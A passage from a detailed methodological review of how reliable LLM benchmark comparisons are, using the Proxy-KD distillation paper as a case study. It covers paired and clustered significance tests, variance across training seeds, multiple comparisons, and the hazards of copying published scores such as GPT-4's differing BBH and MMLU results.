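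Proxy-KD raised the scores of the older student, Llama-1-7B, by 4.3 points on ARC and 3.1 on GSM8K. These gains are close to those for Llama-2-7B, which makes the GSM8K gain more believable than its margin alone would. On BBH, however, Llama-1-7B gained only 1.8 points, compared with 6.7 for Llama-2-7B. The choice of questions can't easily explain a difference that large, so the benefit on BBH must depend on the student or on chance in training.

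The older student's MMLU score is probably misprinted. The printed score is 41.88, which is 3.3 points below plain black-box distillation. But the printed average of 52.09 is correct only if the score is 46.88, which would be 1.7 points above plain black-box distillation.

### Comparing answers question by question

The margins so far use only the totals, as if the two students had taken different tests. In fact they answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this to reduce the error. For right-or-wrong marks, the standard method is McNemar's test:

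z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions that only model A got right, and c is the number that only model B got right. The test ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models were equally good, each remaining question would be equally likely to favor either one. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would then occur by chance only 5 percent of the time.

On GSM8K, Proxy-KD's student has a net lead of 47 questions, but z also depends on how many questions the two students marked differently:

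| Right only with Proxy-KD | Right only with GPT-4's text alone | Questions that differ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 103 | 253 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 253 | 553 | 2.0 |
| about 353 | about 306 | about 660 | 1.8 |

The last row shows the case where the two students' results are independent, and its z matches the unpaired result. The gain is significant at the 5 percent level if the students differ on no more than 575 questions. The true number is probably within that limit, because both students started from the same checkpoint and learned from GPT-4's answers. But the paper reports only totals, so readers can't check.

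Papers could solve this without publishing every answer. Miller gives a version of the paired error that needs only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' marks:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

Miller recommends that papers report the difference between two models' scores along with its standard error, its 95 percent confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores, but few distillation papers do so.

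When a paper omits this information, readers can make a rough estimate. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired error of a difference is about the same as the error of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 and makes the margins about 30 percent smaller. This approximation didn't hold for chain-of-thought answers at low temperature, and greedy GSM8K answers usually contain reasoning, so the figures below are only a guide.

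| Benchmark | Gain | 95% margin by Wang's rule | Detectable gain, paired | Detectable gain, totals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | +1.88 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | +4.24 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| BBH | +6.72 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| CSQA | +0.75 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | +3.56 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| MMLU | +1.53 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The last two columns show how large a true gain has to be for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. This is larger than the margin because, if the true gain equaled the margin, the measured gain would fall below it in half of all experiments. A paired test would detect a true gain of 2 points on GSM8K less than a third of the time.

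Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models, and suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The calculation assumes each question's score is the model's probability of answering correctly, which varies less than a score of 0 or 1. If greedy answers are scored 0 or 1, with accuracy near 50 percent and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, a benchmark needs about 2,200 questions. Of the six benchmarks, only AGIEval, BBH and MMLU have that many.

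### Greedy decoding does not remove the error

Greedy scores barely change when someone reruns the test, but this doesn't make them precise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process video and images, ran one model three times with greedy decoding and found a standard deviation below 0.5 points on each task measured. It warns that this is no basis for judging whether two models differ, because every run used the same questions.

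Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across the questions. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of the score on a question is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. Greedy decoding in effect rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which removes the sampling noise but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total stays the same.

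The advantage of sampling is that researchers can average its noise away. With K answers per question, the variance in this example is

1/12 + 1/(6K)

Sampling five answers per question reduces the standard error by about 32 percent, which would lower it from 1.37 points to about 0.94 on GSM8K. More greedy runs wouldn't help, because they would mostly give each question the same score.

Wang's measurements fit this account. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer code, most of the noise at temperature 0.2 came from the choice of questions. At temperature 0.8, most of it came from sampling the answers, but the total was about the same. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models scoring near 50 percent have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test with one answer per question to detect the difference. Pairing the models' results by question and averaging over several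 answers to each question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

### Related questions count for less

The formulas assume that each question is a separate draw from the pool. Several questions about one reading passage break this assumption, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for questions in the same group, or cluster:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

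Here sᵢ is the mark on question i, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If marks within a cluster tend to rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the error grows.

The correction can be large. On MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages, it raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10 percent.

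AGIEval has the clearest clusters of the six benchmarks because its English reading questions share passages. Even if a model got the same mark on both copies of every repeated SAT question in *Lion*'s subset, the duplicates would raise the standard error by only about 8 percent. The shared passages would raise it further.

BBH's tasks count as clusters if a paper's claim extends beyond them. If the claim is only that a student is better at these 23 tasks, the tasks are fixed and the ordinary standard error is reasonable. A claim about reasoning in general treats them as a sample of all possible reasoning tasks, and 23 is a small sample. The standard error is then roughly the standard deviation of the 23 task gains divided by √23, so Proxy-KD's 6.72-point gain would be significant only if that standard deviation was below about 15.5 points. Chen and colleagues don't publish the gains by task,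 but the gains could vary this much, since one badly marked task can lose nearly all its points.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired test into a single statistical model that compares several students on the same clustered questions. The paper cautions that this model assumes the same degree of similarity among questions in every cluster, while Miller's formula allows it to vary widely between clusters. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs paired and clustered tests.

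Even a correct clustered standard error accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Solomon Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported. Wang lists Messing's study among those that also measure variation from prompts and from the models that judge answers.

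### Six tests and one average

Testing six benchmarks creates more chances for a false positive. If a method had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the six would pass the 5 percent threshold 26 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent among the tests, which raises the required z from 1.96 to 2.64. With the unpaired errors, only Proxy-KD's gain on BBH passes, and its gain on MMLU falls just short at z = 2.56. With Wang's rule, the gains on ARC, BBH and MMLU pass, and the gain on GSM8K falls just short at 2.59.

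The problem is worse in ablation studies, where researchers remove one part of a method at a time. Chen and colleagues test four such versions of Proxy-KD's student on six benchmarks, which makes 24 comparisons, and chance alone would make about one of them look significant. The paper concludes that giving each training example its own weight "significantly improves the quality of knowledge distillation". Without the weights, the student answered about one fewer question correctly on CSQA and two fewer on GSM8K, and scored 0.72 points higher on ARC. Only the losses of 1.90 points on BBH and 1.88 on MMLU exceed their unpaired margins, and the BBH loss is no longer significant after a correction for six tests.

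Rankings of many models are also less stable than they look. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) resampled a small set of prompts used to rank eight models. The last-place model kept its rank 99 percent of the time, but the middle four kept theirs only 27 to 48 percent.

The average over the six benchmarks has a smaller error than most of the individual scores. Proxy-KD raised the Llama-2-7B student's average from 53.66 to 56.78 percent. The unpaired margin for that gain is about 1.2 points, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain all of it. The gain is the paper's strongest evidence that the Proxy-KD student is better overall than the one trained on GPT-4's text.

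However, the average doesn't show that BBH supplies 36 percent of the gain and CSQA 4 percent. It also weights CSQA's 1,221 questions as heavily as MMLU's 14,042, so ARC, CSQA and GSM8K together account for 78 percent of its error variance.

An average can also be stable while individual scores vary. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports scores for three versions of a small model that shared the first 90 percent of training and finished it on different data. Their averages over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 percent, but their CSQA scores were 64.8, 63.1 and 63.4 percent. That 1.7-point range is more than twice Proxy-KD's gain on CSQA.

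### Training the same student again

A researcher who repeated the whole Proxy-KD experiment would get different scores for three reasons:

- **Questions:** a new test would contain different questions. Researchers can estimate this error from the marks on the existing ones.
- **Decoding:** the same student might write different answers. Sampling causes most of this, but rounding can change greedy answers too.
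- **Training:** a new random seed changes the order of the training examples and some starting values, which produces a different student.

Measuring how much scores vary between training runs requires retraining the student. One greedy run of one trained student can't show this variation, however many questions the test has. The Proxy-KD tables give one score per student and benchmark, with no error bars, so readers can't tell a better method from a lucky training run.

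The most relevant evidence on the size of this variation comes from Cao and colleagues, who trained each of their distilled students with three seeds and tested them with greedy decoding. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.5 to 1.0 points on GSM8K and 0.5 to 1.5 on ARC-Challenge. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two students trained once each by equally good methods would differ by less than 2.2 points in about 95 percent of cases. Proxy-KD's 3.56-point gain on GSM8K is larger than that.

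These error bars don't include the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Cao and colleagues report that their Qwen student scores 48.5 percent on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 1.0, while the best standard distillation method scores 44.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Training variation can't easily explain the 3.6-point lead. But the unpaired margin of error from the choice of questions is again about 3.8 points for a single pair of runs, and averaging three runs only partly reduces it.

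Adding the training and question errors together would count some noise twice. If retraining flips individual marks at random, a paired test already includes those flips in b and c, but it doesn't account for a whole run turning out better or worse. Wang found both patterns among models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance would predict, and on another, fewer did.

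*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs that fine-tuned the same model on the same reasoning, mostly written by stronger models, and differed only in the seed. With greedy decoding on 1,000 Greek questions, the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The second run produced a generally worse model, which left out the requested answer line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others, and scored about 20 points lower on logic problems.

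The standard deviation of those scores is 4.4 points, and the 95 percent margin of error from the choice of questions is 3.4 points. The researchers calculated that they would need about 11 training runs per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect, but they didn't have the resources for either. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and Cao and colleagues found no variation this large.

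In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten seven-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the random starting values, and measured how much their scores varied on five of the six benchmarks. The table compares this variation with the standard error from the choice of questions, which is the paper's 95 percent margin divided by 1.96.

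| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation between training runs | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 23.4 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| BBH | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MMLU | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Training variation is larger than the question error on BBH and MMLU when one standard deviation is compared with one standard error. These two benchmarks have the most questions, so a paper that reports only the question error will overstate its precision most on them. Madaan and colleagues conclude that training variation is generally well below the 95 percent margin, but they compare one standard deviation with a margin of 1.96 standard errors.

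If Proxy-KD's students varied this much, variation between training runs alone could produce a difference of about 1.6 points on MMLU, slightly more than the reported gain, and 2.4 points on BBH, far less than the reported 6.7-point gain. These estimates may be too high, because distilled students start from the same trained checkpoint, while these ten models started from different random weights. The ten models also scored close to chance on MMLU and solved few GSM8K problems.

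### A re-evaluation of reasoning models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested whether published improvements hold up when every model gets the same careful evaluation. They first measured how much scores changed for reasons unrelated to the model, using nine reasoning models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, including models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The tests were AIME'24 (30 questions), AMC'23 (40 questions from another mathematics contest) and MATH500.

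Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with 20 random seeds at temperature 0.8. In the text, they report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points, but the maximum for 30 independent answers is about 9. In their final results, the standard deviations for AIME'24 are mostly between 2 and 9 points. Averages became much more stable with ten runs, which they recommend as a minimum for small tests.

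Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures usually gave better scores but more variation between runs. Changing top-p moved averages by up to 8 points. The paper recommends choosing the best settings for each model and keeping them fixed across tests.

They also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs. On AIME'24, scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over seeds. Hardware may not explain all of this, because with ten sampled runs per cluster, chance alone would typically spread the five averages over about 3 to 6 points.

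Two evaluation programs both scored DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B at 26.6 percent on AIME'24, but they scored s1.1-7B at 22.2 and 17.7 percent. Each program ran the 30 questions three times, so the 4.5-point gap is about four answers out of 90 and could be due to chance rather than a difference between the programs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the models on one type of GPU with one program, using the best settings for each model. They ran the three smallest tests ten times and the others three times. The table shows average scores for some of the models.

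| Model | Further training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | None | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 | 53.2 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 38.7 |
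| s1.1-7B | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 | 48.2 |
| OpenThinker-7B | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 | 55.6 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter baseline is a distilled student. Other groups had trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the re-evaluation the models scored about the same as the original student. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. Other models improved on AIME'24 but not significantly on the newer AIME'25, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the older tests.

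That verdict may be too harsh on some models. STILL-3 averaged 6.0 points above the original student on AIME'24. With ten runs each, the standard error from sampling is about 2.3 points, so sampling probably doesn't explain the lead. The choice of the 30 questions is a more likely explanation, and extra runs can't reduce the error from that choice. On AIME'25, STILL-3 led by only 1.7 points.

The gains from training on a teacher's reasoning held up much better in the re-evaluation. OpenThinker-7B beat the model it started from by 18 to 19 points on both AIME tests, 11 on MATH500 and 17 on OlympiadBench. Such training is black-box distillation, so these results support the claim that distillation can greatly improve a student's mathematics. They provide less support for claims about small differences between distillation methods. One successor, OpenThinker2, did better than OpenThinker on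 the AIME tests but worse on MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

Scores would vary much less on the six benchmarks than in these experiments, because the benchmarks have more questions, the questions are easier, and the answers are usually shorter. Even if answers were equally unstable, a standard deviation of 5 points on AIME'24 would fall to about 0.75 on GSM8K because GSM8K has more questions. On MATH500, the measured standard deviation was mostly below 2 points.

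## Numbers copied from other papers

A lead far larger than its margin of error can still mean little if the two scores come from different tests. This often happens when researchers copy a score from another paper instead of running the model themselves. Of the 22 rows in the Proxy-KD paper's main table, Chen and colleagues produced eleven and copied the other eleven, including GPT-4's, from earlier work. They mark the baselines they ran with a symbol. According to the caption, the unmarked results come "from their original papers" and all models answered zero-shot with greedy decoding. For several copied scores, at least one of these statements is wrong.

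### Where GPT-4's scores came from

The GPT-4 row gives no source for its five scores, but each matches a figure published elsewhere. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, give 86.4 percent for MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt, and 92.0 percent for GSM8K with five examples and a chain of thought. They tested the base model, but outside users could use only the chat version.

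OpenAI's report has no BBH score because it leaves out BIG-Bench. The 88.0 for GPT-4 in the Proxy-KD table matches a result in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of datasets for instruction training. That result used prompts with three solved examples, each with its reasoning written out. The match doesn't prove that Chen and colleagues took the number from there, but other BBH results for GPT-4 show that a zero-shot run is unlikely to have produced a score this high.

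| Benchmark | GPT-4 in the Proxy-KD table | Matching source | How that source ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 56.40 | AGIEval's makers | Zero-shot, greedy, English and Chinese tasks |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.26 | Mitra and colleagues | Zero-shot, greedy |
| BBH | 88.0 | *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Three examples with chain of thought |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | Achiam and colleagues | Five examples with chain of thought |
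| MMLU | 86.4 | Achiam and colleagues | Five examples |

Only the AGIEval and ARC scores match the caption, and the AGIEval score has a different problem. GPT-4's score averages tasks in two languages, while the Orca 2 scores in the same column average nine tasks, all in English. As a result, the larger Orca 2 model, at 49.93, appears to be only 6.5 points behind GPT-4. The GPT-4 scores in the AGIEval paper average 65.3 on those nine tasks, which would put Orca 2 about 15 points behind. Mitra and colleagues report that their own GPT-4 runs on AGIEval scored even higher.

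### How far the student is from its teacher

Mitra and colleagues ran GPT-4 zero-shot with greedy decoding on four of the same benchmarks besides AGIEval. The table shows how the gap between GPT-4 and the Llama-2-7B student trained with Proxy-KD changes if their GPT-4 scores replace the printed ones.

| Benchmark | Student | GPT-4, printed score | Gap | GPT-4, zero-shot score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
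| ARC-Challenge | 71.09 | 93.26 | 22.17 | 93.26 | 22.17 |
| BBH | 53.40 | 88.0 | 34.60 | 69.04 | 15.64 |
| GSM8K | 53.07 | 92.0 | 38.93 | 85.52 | 32.45 |
| MMLU | 51.35 | 86.4 | 35.05 | 80.61 | 29.26 |

The gap shrinks by about a sixth on GSM8K and MMLU and by more than half on BBH, which changes how effective the method looks. On BBH, Proxy-KD scored 6.72 points higher than training the student on GPT-4's text alone. That closes 16 percent of the remaining distance to GPT-4 if GPT-4 scores 88.0, and 30 percent if it scores 69.04. The aligned proxy scored 66.04 on BBH, which is 22 points below the higher GPT-4 score and 3 below the lower one, so readers could reach opposite conclusions about how well the alignment worked.

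The zero-shot figures fit the caption better, but they are not a reliable measure of the gap either. Another group produced them with its own prompts and extraction program, and their BBH score covers only multiple-choice tasks. Some of the task scores also look too low. GPT-4 got 51.6 percent on "web of lies", yes-or-no puzzles about who is telling the truth, where guessing would get about 50. On questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it got 40.4 percent and the smaller Orca 2 model got 62.0. GPT-4 may have answered without reasoning, or the program may have failed to find a choice in some of its answers.

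GPT-4's published BBH scores vary enormously. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, lists another one.

| How GPT-4 answered BBH | Source | GPT-4 | Position of the Proxy-KD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples with reasoning | *How Far Can Camels Go?* | 88.0 | 34.6 points behind |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | *ChatGLM* | 83.1 | 29.7 points behind |
| No examples, no request for reasoning | Mitra and colleagues | 69.04 | 15.6 points behind |
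| Three examples with answers only | *How Far Can Camels Go?* | 50.9 | 2.5 points ahead |

The highest and lowest scores come from the same paper, and the main difference between them is whether the examples included reasoning. If Chen and colleagues had copied the lowest, their seven-billion-parameter student would appear to have outscored GPT-4. The same problem occurs with GSM8K. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, GPT-4 solved 92.5 percent of 200 sampled problems when the examples included reasoning and 35.0 percent when they didn't, which is well below the student's 53.07 percent.

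This affects any statement about how close a student came to GPT-4. To support such a statement, Chen and colleagues would have had to run GPT-4 with the same prompts and marking they used for the students. The comparison between Proxy-KD and the baselines they ran themselves is unaffected.

### Students copied from the Orca 2 paper

Most of the copied scores for 13-billion-parameter students also differ from what the caption suggests. They match results from tests that Mitra and colleagues ran for the Orca 2 paper, including tests of other groups' models, and not only results from those models' original papers. This is an advantage in one respect, because the tests were zero-shot and greedy and used the same marking program for every model.

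The row for the first Orca model combines scores from at least two sources. Its ARC, GSM8K and MMLU scores match the Orca 2 paper, but its AGIEval and BBH scores do not. The row lists 41.7 on AGIEval and 49.7 on BBH, while the Orca 2 paper's results imply 45.69 and 47.84. The row's AGIEval and BBH scores probably come from the first Orca paper's own evaluation.

WizardLM is a student trained on ChatGPT's answers. Two of the scores in its row belong to other models in the Orca 2 paper.

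| Benchmark | WizardLM-13B in the Proxy-KD table | WizardLM-13B in the Orca 2 paper | Model with the printed score in the Orca 2 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 38.25 | 38.25 | WizardLM-13B |
| ARC-Challenge | 74.74 | 50.43 | Orca-1-13B |
| GSM8K | 48.60 | 48.60 | WizardLM-13B |
| MMLU | 55.00 | 42.81 | WizardLM-70B |

The remaining score, 38.47 on BBH, is within about 0.1 points of the average of WizardLM-13B's task scores. The two mismatches look like copying errors, since the models are close together in the original table. The second version of the Proxy-KD preprint has the same figures, though a later version may differ.

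These slips make Proxy-KD look worse. With the printed scores, WizardLM-13B beats the 7B Proxy-KD student by 3.7 points on both ARC and MMLU. With the scores from the Orca 2 paper, the student leads by 20.7 points on ARC and 8.5 on MMLU.

An accurately copied score can also include another group's marking errors. WizardLM-13B scored 1.07, 1.60 and 0.00 percent on three two-choice BBH tasks, where random guessing would score about 50 percent. The marking program probably couldn't read most of its answers. Scoring 50 percent on those three tasks would have raised WizardLM's BBH average by 6.4 points. The student model Vicuna has a copied BBH score of 23.3, which is also below what guessing would score on the multiple-choice tasks.

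Chen and colleagues rely on copied scores when they write that Proxy-KD outperforms even larger students on BBH and GSM8K. However, the larger Orca 2 model scored higher on GSM8K, with 59.14 percent against 53.07 for Proxy-KD. Proxy-KD leads Orca 2 by 3.2 points on BBH, but Orca 2 scored only 10.8 percent on one BBH task with two possible answers. Random guessing on that task would have raised Orca 2's average enough to cut the lead to 1.5 points.

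Researchers must also choose which score to copy when a paper reports several for the same model. The table lists the smaller Orca 2 model at 47.23 percent on GSM8K, its score with an empty system message, rather than the 55.72 percent it reached with the cautious one. The Proxy-KD student of the same size scores between the two, so it beats Orca 2 only when compared with the lower score. The empty message is a reasonable choice for a comparison with plain prompts, but a footnote could have mentioned the other score.

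Copied scores can also come from models trained for a different purpose. The highest CSQA score in the table, 84.93, comes from an 11-billion-parameter student in an earlier distillation paper, while Chen and colleagues measured 82.18 for their 70-billion-parameter proxy. The smaller model may have been trained on more questions of this kind, or the earlier paper may have used a different test procedure.

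### The missing white-box teacher

The Proxy-KD table has no row for Llama-2-70B-Chat, the teacher of the white-box baselines, so readers can't tell whether a student scored low because the method was poor or because the teacher was. Since Mitra and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B-Chat, it is tempting to fill the gap with their results:

| Benchmark | Llama-2-70B-Chat in the Orca 2 paper | Student, standard white-box loss | Student, MiniLLM |
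|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 67.66 | 66.87 | 63.25 |
| BBH | 44.68 | 35.68 | 53.11 |
| GSM8K | 52.01 | 44.12 | 44.64 |
| MMLU | 58.54 | 51.42 | 51.32 |

The BBH row shows why this doesn't work. The student trained with MiniLLM, one of the white-box variants, would be 8.4 points ahead of a teacher ten times its size, while the one trained with the standard loss would be 9 points behind. Chen and colleagues may have used different BBH tasks, prompts or extraction rules, and any of these could also produce the lead, though a student can sometimes beat its teacher. In the Orca 2 tests, Llama-2-70B-Chat scored only 9.2 percent on the yes-or-no "web of lies" puzzles, so its BBH score probably understates what it could do.

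The researchers could easily have measured this teacher, since its weights are public and they had already run it to write the training answers for the white-box students. The aligned proxy is the only teacher whose scores they measured and reported themselves. The Proxy-KD student is 12.6 points behind the proxy on BBH, 25.2 on GSM8K and 17.3 on MMLU, and these gaps are more trustworthy than the gaps between the student and GPT-4.

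### Published and re-measured MMLU scores

Published scores often differ from independently measured ones. Mai and Liang reran 25 models on all 57 MMLU subjects for *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). They gave each model the same five solved examples per subject and required it to write the answer letter. The prompts were identical except for small changes that Anthropic's Claude models needed. The table shows some of the results.

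| Model | Published score | Re-measured score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 45.8 | +0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.9 | 69.5 | +0.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

Both GPT-4 scores come from the same test questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the 4-point drop. Differences of this size can change rankings. Claude 2.1 leads Mixtral 8x22B by 0.9 points in the published scores and trails it by 4.3 in the new ones.

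All eight models available only through their companies' servers scored below their published figures, by an average of 3.1 points, while the 17 models with public weights scored 0.5 points above theirs on average. A typical distillation paper compares a company's published score for the teacher with a new measurement of an open student model. This will tend to exaggerate the gap between them, although results from 25 models on one benchmark can't establish by how much.

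Mai and Liang list several possible reasons for the differences. Some developers used unusual prompting methods or published too little of their prompts for anyone else to recreate them. OpenAI tested a snapshot of GPT-4 that outsiders couldn't use, so part of GPT-4's 4-point drop could reflect a real difference between two versions of the model.

A rerun isn't automatically more accurate than the published score. Google reported 71.8 percent for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Mai and Liang measured 70.0. They cite another group that got 65.2, also with five examples. The two independent measurements differ by 4.8 points, more than the 1.8 points between Mai and Liang's score and Google's.

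Developers sometimes compare scores obtained with different methods, even when scores from the same method are available. A Google blog post compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04 percent on MMLU with GPT-4's 86.4 percent. GPT-4's score came from a standard prompt with five examples, while Gemini Ultra's came from sampling many chains of thought and taking the majority answer when enough of them agreed. With the standard five-example prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent, 2.7 points below GPT-4.

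Claims stated as percentages of a teacher's or competitor's score have the same weakness. *ChatGLM* reports that GLM-4 reaches 96.3 percent of GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU, using the published GPT-4 score of 86.4. This implies a score of about 83.2 for GLM-4, slightly above the 82.4 that Mai and Liang measured for GPT-4. The same result could support a claim that GLM-4 trails GPT-4 or matches it, depending on which GPT-4 score is used.

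### Why researchers copy scores

Machine translation researchers had this problem before language models became the main subject of benchmarks. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined the evaluations in 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020. Most papers in this field report BLEU, which measures how closely a program's translation overlaps with a human one. Recent papers tended to copy BLEU scores from earlier work and claim an improvement over them without checking that the systems had used exactly the same training, tuning and test data, or that the scores were comparable. A growing number also relied on differences in BLEU alone, with no significance test and no human evaluation.

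One good reason to copy scores, however, is cost. Rerunning the models in the eleven copied rows on all six benchmarks would mean generating about 350,000 answers. Researchers who rerun everything may save money in ways that add other errors. For example, *How Far Can Camels Go?* used only 200 GSM8K problems, so GPT-4's score of 92.5 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.7 points.

Sometimes an exact rerun is impossible. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the GPT-4 snapshot behind the published score of 86.4. Mai and Liang couldn't give Claude 2 their standard prompts because Anthropic's servers rejected prompts that weren't formatted as a conversation. Claude 3 accepted the prompts but replied in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter. Researchers who evaluate a closed model have to accept such limits or copy a score from the developer,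 who can get around them.

Copying a published score can also be fairer to the other model. Its developers know which prompt and settings suit it, while a competitor has little reason to spend time finding them. WizardLM's score of 0.00 on a two-option task came from a rerun by the developers of a rival model. Mitra and colleagues also report that ChatGPT scored 9 points lower on RACE, a reading benchmark, in their test than in another published evaluation. They suggest that a different ChatGPT version or prompt could be the cause.

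It is often fairest to report both the developers' own score, which shows what the model can do with settings chosen for it, and a score from rerunning the model under the new paper's protocol, which shows how it compares with the new student.

### When a copied score is good enough

How accurate a copied score must be depends on the claim. GPT-4 is much better at MMLU than a student scoring 51 percent, whether GPT-4's score is 80 or 86. Claiming that one student is 3 points better than another requires much more accurate scores, and published and re-measured MMLU scores can differ by 4 or 5 points, enough to create or hide such a lead. On BBH, where GPT-4's published scores span 37 points, even a 20-point gap means little unless both models had the same opportunity to reason.

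A paper that copies a score should also record how the original researchers obtained it. Marie and colleagues found that machine translation researchers had been slow to adopt tools for reporting standardized scores, and proposed a guideline and a simple method for rating an evaluation's credibility. For language models, Mai and Liang publish every prompt and prediction with the scores, so other researchers can check whether they ran the same test. The LM Evaluation Harness provides a shorter record, a version number that identifies the test definition used to produce a score.

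Even a few lines in an appendix would help. The table gives such a record for the two BBH scores behind the 34.6-point gap, assuming GPT-4's score came from *How Far Can Camels Go?*.

| Detail | GPT-4, 88.0 | Proxy-KD student, 53.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 23 | Not specified |
| Solved examples | Three | None |
| Reasoning | Written out in the examples | Not specified |
| Decoding | Greedy, up to 512 tokens by default | Greedy, limit not specified |
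| Marking | First word after "So the answer is", or the whole response if the phrase is missing | Not specified |

Greedy decoding is the only confirmed match, and the number of examples differs. With this record, a reader would know not to treat the 34.6 points as a measure of what the student failed to learn.

Researchers who can't rerun every model can rerun one as a check. Orca 2's weights are public, so Chen and colleagues could have tested its smaller version with their own prompts and scoring program. Results close to the copied ones would have given readers more confidence in the other scores copied from the Orca 2 paper. A score of 55 on BBH instead of the copied 45.93 would have shown that the two evaluations weren't comparable on that benchmark, and would have put the Proxy-KD student's lead over the larger Orca 2 model in doubt. Adjusting every copied score by the difference wouldn't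 fix this, because a change in prompts or scoring can help one model and hurt another.

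## What accuracy says about what the student learned from its teacher

The accuracies of the undistilled student, the distilled student and the teacher don't show how much of the student's improvement came from the teacher, or whether the student now answers questions the same way the teacher does. This is true even if researchers run all three models themselves with the same prompts and marking rules.

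### The share of the gap closed

One way to summarize the three scores is to calculate how far distillation moved the student from its old score toward the teacher's:

share of the gap closed = (student − undistilled student) / (teacher − undistilled student)

A share of 0 percent means the student's score didn't change, 100 percent means it matched the teacher's, and anything higher means it exceeded the teacher's.

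In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distilled two Llama teachers of different sizes into the same three-billion-parameter student. They scored the models on GSM8K at temperature 0, giving the undistilled student solved examples in its prompt.

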